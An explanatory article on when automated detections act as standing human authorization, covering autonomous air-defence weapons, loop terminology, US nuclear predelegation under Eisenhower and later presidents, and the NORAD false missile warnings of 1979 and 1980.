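# When Automated Detections Are Treated as Standing Human Authorization

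## Detection, authorization and advance permission

Armies, nuclear commands and trading firms use machines that detect something, classify it, and then act or prompt a person to act. Often someone in charge has approved the category in advance. For example, a navy may approve firing at any incoming missile and leave a machine to determine which objects in the sky are incoming missiles. Officials can later cite that approval as the human decision in a case that no human examined. How far the approval amounts to a decision about that case depends on details that phrases like "a human in the loop" tend to leave out.

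Suppose an army base has a gun for shooting down small drones. A radar and a camera scan the sky, and software compares their data with stored patterns to label each object "bird", "friendly drone", "hostile drone" or "unknown". On Monday morning the base commander signs an order allowing the gun to fire on anything the software labels "hostile drone". On Thursday night the software gives that label to an object two kilometres away, and the gun destroys it. The commander is asleep and learns of it the next morning.

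The example is realistic. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, uses a sentry gun to illustrate a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. Militaries have also used short-range missile defences this way for years, usually with someone watching who can stop the system from firing.

### Four steps and one rule

Shooting down the object involved four steps. The sensors made a detection, which is a system's report that something is present. The software made a classification by putting the object in a category. The shot also needed an authorization, which is a decision that an action may go ahead, made by someone entitled to make it. The commander had given that authorization on Monday, so the gun fired after the object was classified.

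Engineers divide the work in a similar way. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a designer can consider how far to automate each. But choosing an action is different from authorizing it. Software can pick the best moment to fire, but rank and law determine whether anyone had the right to permit firing.

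The steps also fail separately. The radar may miss a drone altogether. It may track a real drone perfectly well, only for the software to label a farmer's crop-sprayer hostile. Or the label may be correct and the commander may have had no business permitting fire over a village. In this example the label is the weak point, because no sensor measures hostility. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, radio signals and so on, and the software looks for a match with what the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls a "target profile", a generalized description of the sort of thing to hit. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war.)

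The commander's order has the form "if the system reports X, then Y may go ahead", so the system's classification also serves as authorization. A soldier who had to authorize each shot could doubt a wrong label, but under this order a wrong label leads to a wrong shot unless somebody steps in.

The commander presumably meant to permit fire on hostile drones, but the gun is allowed to fire on whatever the software labels a hostile drone. The difference between the two is the software's mistakes. If an engineer lowers the match score needed for the label from 90 to 80 per cent, the gun is allowed to shoot at more things, even though the commander's order has not changed.

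Permission of this kind, given in advance for every future case that meets stated conditions, is a standing authorization. It is closely related to predelegation, in which a leader gives subordinates advance authority that the leader would normally use case by case, as US presidents did for some uses of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe predelegation as authorizing military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". That description also fits the gun, but under predelegation an officer still has to judge whether the conditions hold, and nobody at the base does that.

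### Approving a category and approving a case

A person can agree to a rule without deciding any case under it. For example, a customer who sets up a direct debit for electricity has agreed to pay the bills but has made no decision about the March bill. Most people accept this, partly because a bank can refund a mistaken payment.

The ICRC bases much of its legal argument on the same gap. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular person or object that will trigger it, and probably will not know when or where it will strike. But under the laws of war, people must judge whether an attack is lawful in its circumstances. If the weapon needs no human input after activation, the ICRC reasons, its users must make that judgement at activation for every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC concedes that lawyers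 disagree about when an "attack" with such a weapon begins.

That demand is hard to meet, and how hard depends on the target. A warship that is a military objective on Monday will almost certainly still be one on Thursday, but a soldier may have surrendered by then. The ICRC therefore wants limits on what such weapons may attack, for how long and where, and a ban on those that target people. It has been campaigning for a treaty, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a Geneva conference in November failed to open negotiations on one.

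A standing authorization can still involve real human decisions. The ICRC holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even if its makers describe the machine as "deciding". The base commander could take care over the Monday order by testing the software against the local birds, closing the airspace to civilian drones and letting the order lapse at dawn. These decisions save lives, but they are decisions about a rule, whereas an earlier ICRC paper, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, calls for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack.

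An approval can also cover something between one object and a whole category. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* examines how broadly that phrase could be read. The Pentagon's own examples are fairly narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad, but the policy does not define the boundary. The article imagines a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts them down one at a time, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that the operator selected. The operator approved something close to a specific target, but the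 swarm would be using that approval more like permission to attack a category.

A weapon can act on advance authorization without artificial intelligence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the US definition of an autonomous weapon, a system that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines. The paper treats this breadth as a fault, but it is useful for thinking about authorization. For example, a person who lays a mine approves in advance, for years to come, an explosion under anything heavy enough to set it off.

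### Needing a yes and allowing a no

Now put a soldier at a screen beside the gun. There are two quite different jobs the soldier might have.

In one design, the gun cannot fire until the soldier presses a button for that particular object. This is called having a human in the loop. In the other, the screen shows a ten-second countdown, and the gun fires when it ends unless the soldier presses "abort". This is called having a human on the loop. The soldier can stop the action but, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the system does not require human input to choose or attack a target. Removing the soldier or the abort button would make the system fully automated.

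Approving an action and vetoing one can look alike to an observer. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that lists them as adjacent levels. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion "if the operator approves". At level six it allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the soldier does nothing, because they have fainted, are looking at another screen or can't decide, the gun fires at level six but not at level five.

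Aviation researchers call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies* found a strong preference for consent, mostly because the pilots wanted to keep control. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. But pilots are least likely to catch a mistake and use the veto when they are short of time or have a high workload.

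The value of a veto depends on how much time and information the human has. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises the question of whether a weapon is under human control at all if a human frames the selection of targets, the weapon chooses the specific target, and the human then has a very short time to object. Objecting early is hard to justify because the operator has seen very little, but waiting to see more may leave too little time to stop the weapon from firing.

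Requiring a person's approval before a machine acts does not guarantee a real check either. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports an experiment in which 30 pilots each flew eight descents. In each descent, an air traffic clearance contained conflicting goals, or the automatic systems were about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots had to agree before the machine acted, but they often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the action through. A human review is nominal if it exists on paper but has little or no chance of changing the outcome, and a required approval can be as nominal as an unused veto. Distinguishing a nominal review from a real one requires evidence about how the reviewers perform.

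People also differ on which steps they count as part of the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself to the target after a pilot decides to launch it. There is a human in the loop if the loop includes the launch decision, but not if it includes only what happens after launch. By the same reasoning, the base commander could count the whole week as one loop and report that a human was in the loop on Thursday night because of Monday's signature. The definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012 rules this out, at least on paper, because it refers to an operator's authorization to engage "specific targets".

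Inspecting a weapon's hardware won't always show whether a human must approve each engagement. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes Brian Cox on a weapon that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". Just Security describes a similar case, the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each engagement. A change of policy, or of a setting, could replace that required approval with a chance to veto, without any change to the drone.

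Even officers who work with these weapons can get the rules wrong. In 2021 a US colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human to authorize the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser standard. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that it may be time to drop the loop vocabulary for autonomous weapons because it falsely implies that someone is watching continuously. The terms are probably too well established to drop, and they do no harm as long as one asks which action the loop contains.

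### Why people give permission in advance

The commander had good reasons for signing. A drone two kilometres away and flying at 40 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds, which may be enough time to wake somebody but is hardly enough to brief them. Missiles are far faster. Hawley and colleagues are frank about the damage that badly designed automation does, but they still conclude that faster threats force air defence to automate much of the work.

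The problem gets worse when many drones arrive at once. If 40 arrive together, a soldier who has to approve each shot gets a little over one second per drone. At that rate, the soldier is in effect approving a category of targets, even though each shot requires a separate button press.

Leaders also give permission in advance because they may be unable to reach their forces later. Before radio, naval captains left port with orders that covered what their governments could foresee. Feaver and Geers trace advance permission to use nuclear weapons to a harsher form of the same problem. An enemy might cut communications or kill the leaders first, and forces that needed a fresh order would then be useless. Instructions written beforehand stand in for the order the leader would have given, and they cost next to nothing compared with a communications network able to survive a nuclear attack. But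 Feaver and Geers warn that it is hard for leaders to know in advance what they would want done in a situation they can only dimly imagine.

The remaining reason is that people under stress make terrible mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls his US Army Ranger platoon making such a mistake twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. A rested commander with a lawyer in the room and a week of test results may well write a rule that works better than an exhausted soldier's judgement at three in the morning. Ramos, however, uses the experience as part of a case for human judgement, as his subtitle makes clear. A rule made in calm conditions will be steadier than a frightened person in the cases its author foresaw, but in other cases that person may be the only one able to notice that something is wrong.

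It would be unfair to measure every standing authorization against an officer with plenty of time and a clear picture, because the realistic alternative is sometimes a hurried guess or no defence at all.

### What to ask of each case

Whether an advance approval amounted to a decision about what later happened depends on the facts of each case. These differ a good deal between a missile warning centre and a trading desk, but the same six questions apply to both.

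1. What did a person approve? It may have been one object, a group that somebody had seen, or anything that earned a certain label. At the base it was a label.
2. Who approved it, and were they entitled to? An engineer who sets a threshold may shape the outcome more than the officer who signs the order.
3. How long before the action did they approve it, and what could have changed since? The commander's order was three days old.
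4. What did the machine settle without anyone's help? The gun's software settled that an object was there, that it was a hostile drone, and when to shoot.
5. What evidence did the reviewer have, if there was a reviewer? A soldier who sees only the words "hostile drone" on a screen can repeat the software's conclusion but can't check it. A camera picture, or a call to the control tower, would give the soldier something to check it against.
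6. What happened if nobody answered? Some systems stop and wait. Others go ahead, and in those a distracted operator and a consenting one produce the same result.

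## Advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the United States

For much of the Cold War, American officers could in some circumstances fire nuclear weapons without asking the president, because President Dwight Eisenhower had given permission in advance. He gave it first to the air defence forces, for use against enemy bombers. Their authority to fire depended heavily on whether an officer had classified an aircraft as "hostile". He later gave permission to a small group of senior commanders, for use if an attack had begun and there was no time or no way to reach him. These commanders had to establish that the attack was serious and, usually, that Washington could not answer.

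The rule requiring presidential approval to use nuclear weapons began in August 1945. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the military planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August, but President Harry Truman told his commanders to use no more without his explicit approval. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) dates the written policy to 1948. The reasoning is that using a nuclear weapon is a political act, so physical possession of one gives nobody the right to use it. Wellerstein notes that predelegation departs from this norm, though it still presumes that someone higher up held the authority and passed it down.

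### Too little time to ask

In August 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study how technology could protect the country from a surprise attack. Killian's panel of 42 outside experts reported in February 1955. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes its advice on air defence, drawing on work by the historian Christopher Bright. (The Archive is a research group in Washington that gets government papers declassified.)

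Anti-aircraft weapons of the time had trouble hitting jet bombers, which flew high and fast. A small nuclear warhead could destroy a bomber without a direct hit, and the panel wanted such warheads to become "the major armament" of American air defence. It also wanted crews to attack as soon as the warning system had identified the bombers, while they were still far from their targets. Asking the president would have used up that time, because a request had to reach Washington, someone had to find and brief the president, and the order had to travel back to the crew. The panel therefore called for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

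The panel thought that using these weapons would do very little harm to the people underneath. It estimated that all of them together had about the explosive power of one strategic bomb, and that the radioactivity they added to the atmosphere would be "of no consequence at all". This made advance permission much easier to accept, because there is less reason to make anybody wait for an order if firing by mistake does little harm.

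Eisenhower signed the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense" on 18 April 1956. Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, wrote in the 1958 *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that the authorization covered defence against air attack "under specified conditions" over the United States, its territories and the coastal identification zones, which were areas of offshore airspace where aircraft had to identify themselves. The memorandum also lists another item, which the government still withholds.

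The Air Force declared the Genie, a nuclear rocket for interceptor aircraft, operational on 1 January 1957, and the Army followed with the Nike-Hercules, a ground-launched missile. By 1961 the country had more than 3,500 nuclear weapons for air defence, about a fifth of its arsenal, according to the Wilson Center's *Continental Defense in the Eisenhower Era*. Many were based near the cities they protected.

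Eisenhower's authorization was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who ran the Continental Air Defense Command, described it to *U.S. News & World Report* in September 1957. Asked whether he needed the president's permission to use an atomic rocket, he said that he did, but that the president had already approved the use of any weapon at his disposal "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He said he did not have to wire Washington, though he expected to be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

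Partridge had the president's permission for a kind of target, and Eisenhower might learn of a particular shot only after the explosion.

The interview drew little attention until a *New York Times* reporter cited it in October 1958. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, then asked why Partridge's command was still discussing the subject after being ordered to stop. Partridge explained that he had disregarded the order because it was worded so broadly that he couldn't tell whether it applied to him. Quarles sympathised, and the Pentagon wrote a more precise order. Although this was a minor public relations matter, it shows how a capable general could read a written instruction differently from the people who sent it.

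### Who could call an aircraft hostile

"Hostile" was a formal category. Partridge's command issued new rules of engagement on 13 May 1957, with the approval of the State and Defense departments. The rules are set out in *Historical Summary July 1956*, an official command history from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. One reason for the new rules was the arrival of "special weapons", the usual military euphemism for nuclear arms.

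An aircraft that presented "a clear and present danger" to the United States and committed a hostile act was hostile without further discussion. Otherwise a commander had to declare it so. That power went down as far as the commanders of air divisions, who each controlled the weapons in one sector, and to naval commanders in the coastal zones. The aircraft had to lack a proper flight clearance and present a clear and present danger. In addition, one of these had to be true:

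1. It bore the military markings of a known enemy, or of a country causing an air defence emergency.
2. It was in a coastal zone, on a course that would carry it over the continental United States.
3. It failed to meet the identification standards after the command had declared an attack probable or imminent.
4. The behaviour of incoming aircraft showed beyond reasonable doubt that an attack was in progress, and this one seemed to be part of it.
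5. Intelligence indicated that aircraft or other weapons were on their way to attack, and this one seemed to be among them.

The second condition is easy to meet. An airliner bound for New York with faulty paperwork would satisfy it, and would also lack a proper clearance. Only the phrase "clear and present danger" would protect the passengers, and the history records no test for that, so an officer had to judge it. This makes the arrangement different from a gun that fires on a software label, because someone was supposed to think about the particular aircraft.

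That officer had little information for identifying an aircraft. The usual method was to compare its radar track with a flight plan. For the Distant Early Warning Line, the chain of radars across the Arctic, the command planned to allow a difference of one hour and 100 nautical miles between the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wanted a better method, but their initial goal for an improved system started at recognising 95 per cent of friendly traffic, which would leave one friendly aircraft in twenty unidentified.

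The radars also missed many aircraft. In a June 1956 exercise, the Navy sent 120 aircraft against targets on the West Coast, some at 40 feet and others at 42,000. The defenders detected 30 and intercepted 13. When American bombers used jamming equipment against the system that winter, one air defence general reported that they had "completely jammed our radar". A commander might therefore have to judge a possible attack from a few radar tracks, without knowing how many aircraft had gone undetected.

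"Engagement" of an aircraft declared hostile began with visual signals, radio calls and warning bursts, as the situation allowed, and ended in destruction if these failed. A pilot flying alongside could work through those steps, but a missile battery on the ground could not fire warning bursts, so the rules controlled the batteries through four states of fire instead. Under "Weapons Tight", the normal state, crews could fire only at aircraft that someone had identified or declared hostile, or that were committing hostile acts. Under "Weapons Free", they could fire at anything that nobody had identified as friendly, so every unidentified aircraft became a permitted target. The batteries had to stay on Weapons Tight until the command declared an attack probable and imposed emergency controls on air traffic. Under "Discreet Fire", a commander assigned particular targets, and under "Hold Fire",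 crews could not fire.

A broken telephone line could end a Hold Fire order. A division commander could authorize the senior director at a radar centre to give the order, for instance to let friendly aircraft through, but the commander then had to confirm it immediately. If no confirmation arrived, the order lapsed. If communications in a sector failed completely, the local anti-aircraft commander chose the state of fire.

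Canada faced the same bombers but kept tighter control over who could order an attack. Unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or a sector was under a red warning, only Air Vice-Marshal L. E. Wray or his deputy could order one. The Canadian rules specified which acts were hostile, such as opening bomb-bay doors on the approach to a vital area. American batteries near the border needed a Canadian commander's agreement to fire into Canada, normally for each target. The speed of the threat mattered to both countries, but it did not determine how far down the chain of command they had to delegate authority.

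Other arrangements also brought a second person into the decision. At Thule in Greenland, where communications were poor, the local deputy could authorize engagement only after making every effort, within a reasonable time, to contact the division commander, according to NORAD's history of late 1957. In *Request for Authority to Provide Atomic Weapons for U.K. Air Defense Forces* (1959), Secretary of State Christian Herter and the secretary of defense proposed giving Genie rockets to British interceptors. The Royal Air Force would have had to declare a target hostile, and the American commander in Europe or his representative would have had to confirm it.

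The state of alert was a further check, at least over Canada. According to NORAD's history of 1959, an agreement that year let American interceptors carry nuclear weapons there only after NORAD's commander had declared a high state of readiness. At normal readiness, a lost airliner over Canada should therefore not have met a nuclear-armed interceptor.

### The instructions to senior commanders

Permission to shoot down bombers did not help if a first strike killed the president. In 1957 the State and Defense departments drafted a wider authorization. An early version, which Wellerstein (2020) describes in *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*, applied when a commander could not obtain a presidential decision or judged there was no time for one. It excluded minor attacks, limited the commander to the number of weapons necessary, and required an immediate report to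 the president.

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), State Department officials Smith and Bowie advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept giving the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, advance authority to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack cut contact with the president. Eisenhower approved the authorization on 22 May 1957.

Officials spent more than two years turning that document's guidelines into instructions that individual commanders could follow, and Eisenhower reviewed the drafts closely. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes a June 1958 meeting at which Eisenhower remarked that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he wanted them to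 certify that they had shown them to nobody else. In late 1959 the Joint Chiefs had versions ready for the Strategic Air Command and the Atlantic and European commands.

The instructions applied only to a serious attack, not a border skirmish. Burr lists the scenarios: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air or missile attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, or a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

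Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the authority also applied only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a lawful stand-in. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States had three further conditions: the attack had to have "in fact occurred", the commander had to authenticate it by procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs had to be impossible.

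The authority was also temporary, lasting only until the commander could talk to the president or to someone empowered to act for him. Each commander had to make sure that nobody used it "through accident or misinformation", a phrase that came from Eisenhower's tightening of the text. He had in mind an honest mistake, in which an obedient officer who wrongly believed that the conditions held would have thought he was carrying out the president's wishes.

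How a commander was to know that the conditions held is the hardest part to reconstruct, because much of the text is still secret. One surviving passage is troubling because it allowed a commander to infer a nuclear attack from silence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told that commander to try every available means of communication. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. He was to prepare these channels in advance, which made an ordinary radio fault less likely to mislead him. Engineers later designed Perimeter, the Soviet launch system, to similarly treat silence as a possible sign of attack.

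The Atlantic instructions contain one useful precaution. The commander had to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. If communication with Washington was restored an hour later, he might still be able to reverse a mistake by recalling the aircraft, which would be impossible with ballistic missiles.

The Joint Chiefs expressly left the 1956 air defence authority unchanged. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the combined arrangements in a September 1964 memorandum, which the National Security Archive later published. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or a submarine about to launch missiles. For any other use they had to "make every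 effort" to consult him, so far as the survival of their command allowed. After an attack on American forces overseas they could strike the hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under attack.

Eisenhower had called the defensive uses "a very much less serious matter", and he gave commanders the most freedom where he thought a mistake would do the least damage. This was a sensible way to arrange advance permission if he was right about the damage.

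### Passing the authority down

When a president delegates the authority to use nuclear weapons to a few commanders, they may pass it on to many more people. In December 1958 Eisenhower insisted that commanders not delegate the authority to lower levels, such as the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, may nevertheless have given similar authority to commanders below him. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that Felt had done so, for the same reason as Eisenhower. Radio contact between Felt's headquarters in Hawaii and the forces in the western Pacific often failed, and those forces would have been helpless if an attack had come during a failure. Ellsberg was recalling events of more than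 fifty years earlier, and the declassified instructions to other commanders neither confirm nor refute his account.

If he was right, the condition for using nuclear weapons had changed as permission passed down the chain of command. Eisenhower had approved action by a named commander who could not reach the president, but a subordinate with Felt's permission would act because he could not reach Felt. In the Pacific, bad atmospheric conditions could cut off contact with Felt while the president was alive and well in Washington.

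People lower in the chain of command could do little to catch such a departure. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with predelegated authority must have everything needed to give a legitimate launch order. Locks that need codes from Washington would defeat the purpose of predelegation. The commander can therefore also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below.

Some commanders believed they had wide discretion. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of the Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. The 1959 instructions gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons only after an attack had occurred.

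### The Cuban missile crisis

The people who wrote the air defence permission had expected bombers to come from the north. In October 1962, however, Soviet bombers were in Cuba, and Florida had no anti-aircraft missiles. On 24 October NORAD's commander, General John Gerhart, ordered a mobile Nike-Hercules battalion to travel by train from Texas to the Miami area.

The plan for the region allowed only conventional explosives. Gerhart objected in a cable to the Joint Chiefs, arguing that if bombers came from Cuba it was "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability". He reminded them that he already had advance authority to use nuclear weapons and asked whether the regional plan had changed it. He also told them that in most places his Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads.

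The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction in Florida but allowed nuclear weapons to be used against hostile aircraft if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, on duty in their war room, then asked his staff whether it was "a fact" that the sites across the country had so few conventional warheads. They replied that for the most part it was. Thirty-four sites had two each. The battalion going to Florida carried conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles.

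The episode shows that a standing authorization can be narrowed when there is time, and in this crisis officials had days. It also shows that earlier decisions about which warheads to deploy can limit later options. At a site with only nuclear warheads, an order to use conventional weapons amounts to an order not to fire, and a commander facing bombers would have been under great pressure to get the order changed. Top defence officials wanted a limited response, but according to Bright they had not realised how heavily the country's air defences depended on nuclear weapons.

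### From Kennedy to the present

In January 1961 Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that, under the instructions he was inheriting, a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative." According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they remained in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

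Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, came to think that predelegation was "not in the US interest". In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions, which were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. Johnson approved them, but during his election campaign later that year he publicly denied that any such authority existed. Bundy suggested making a statement in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

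By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president was dead or missing. Feaver and Geers report that in October Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders limit the response to one of the two countries and respond to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Until then, it seems, an attack by one country could have led to a nuclear response against both. A president deciding at the time of an attack would surely have asked who was responsible, but the people who wrote the plan had set the response in advance and took years to revise it.

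The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the advance permission, but the analyst Bruce Blair found that predelegation in some form continued until at least the late 1980s. The advance permission for air defence must have fallen out of use by then, because the United States retired its last nuclear anti-aircraft weapon in 1986. In 2017 Feaver and Geers wrote that it was not publicly known whether any predelegation remained. Official statements that only the president can order nuclear use do not rule out predelegation, because a commander with delegated authority would also be acting on the president's order.

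Continued secrecy about the old documents is only weak evidence that advance permission still exists. Burr believes that a Defense Department official opposed full release of Eisenhower's instructions because some of the text related to current war plans. Reviewers of NORAD's 1959 history withheld pages in the 2000s because the pages described "some current rules of engagement", but those rules could concern ordinary interceptions rather than the use of nuclear weapons.

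### Always and never

Specialists call the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order it, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, for unusually strong civilian control, and conclude that predelegation favours "always" and undermines the other two.

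The main argument for advance permission is that it deters an attack on the leadership, since an enemy has less reason to kill the president if commanders can retaliate anyway. The alternatives also had serious defects. The constitutional line of succession ran through officials who mostly knew little about nuclear war plans, and several people might each believe they were in charge as communications failed and recovered. Even an early warning might not help, because a 1978 Pentagon study concluded that a president in Washington could either command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, but not both.

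Yet an enemy can be deterred only by something it knows or suspects. Eisenhower restricted the 1959 instructions to very few people, and historians began to write about them only in the 1980s. A general's hint to Congress that he held "conditional authority" may have done more to deter an attack than the secret document that gave him that authority. Secret predelegation could still make retaliation possible after deterrence had failed, but that is a weaker argument for accepting the risk in peacetime.

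The argument for advance permission in air defence was about time, since nobody could have telephoned the president about each bomber. But according to the headline over Partridge's interview, there would be a two-hour warning, which might have been enough for one presidential decision to release the weapons for that attack. This alternative relied on getting the warning from radars that had detected a quarter of the Navy's aircraft.

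The danger of mistaken use is difficult to measure because no commander ever used the authority. Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation stronger for defensive weapons, which have only minutes to work and would not explode on enemy soil. Bright suggests that these weapons may have been among the most dangerous, because so many were under advance permission in so many places. Both views can be right, since a mistake with a defensive weapon would have done less harm than one with an offensive weapon, but there were far more chances to make one.

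McNamara's worry also suggests that a defensive mistake might not have stayed small. A Nike-Hercules fired in error would have caused a nuclear explosion over North America during the alarm that led to its firing. Officers elsewhere, perhaps with damaged communications, would then have had to decide whether the Soviet Union had attacked. Authentication was supposed to keep them from deciding wrongly, but it depended on sensors and communications that could also be wrong, as NORAD's false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 later showed.

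## The NORAD false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers repeatedly displayed false warnings of large Soviet missile attacks. Nobody fired a weapon, but fighters took off, bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post flew over the Pacific. Several of these steps followed instructions that officers had written in advance for any warning that might appear.

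A false warning had become more dangerous than in the 1950s, when Eisenhower's commanders could retaliate only after an attack. Under launch on warning, the United States would fire its missiles on sensor reports, before any warhead had exploded. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Bruce Blair believed that this option entered American war plans in the late 1970s and weakened the older requirement to confirm an attack before retaliating.

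### From the satellites to the president

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the warning chain began with two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. The PAVE PAWS radars watched for missiles from submarines off the east and west coasts, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) watched for intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. Something that resembles a rocket motor in infrared satellite data, such as a large fire, will not usually resemble a missile on radar, so each kind of sensor was a check on the other.

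NORAD's computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS also sent their data directly to all four posts, but BMEWS sent its data only to NORAD. An officer at SAC could therefore check a NORAD report of submarine-launched missiles against direct satellite and radar data, but could check a report of intercontinental missiles only against direct satellite data.

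An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, BMEWS gave about 15, and an early coastal radar network gave three to seven. Officers needed part of that time to assess the report and reach the president. Robert Gates, a White House aide in those years and later secretary of defense, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

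The officers assessed a report in one of three levels of telephone conference. In a Missile Display Conference, duty officers at the command posts compared their information. A Threat Assessment Conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began the first steps to protect American forces. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president, but nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

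Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, or nearly seven a day over the 18 months. Officers called another 147 to evaluate a possible threat to North America, about one every four days. Most of these conferences resulted from a deliberate choice to make the satellites sensitive, because a less sensitive satellite might miss a real launch. Only four events in those 18 months led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and two of them did not involve computer faults.

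One of these came at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon connected Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to a conference about a radar on the West Coast. The radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have called in Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

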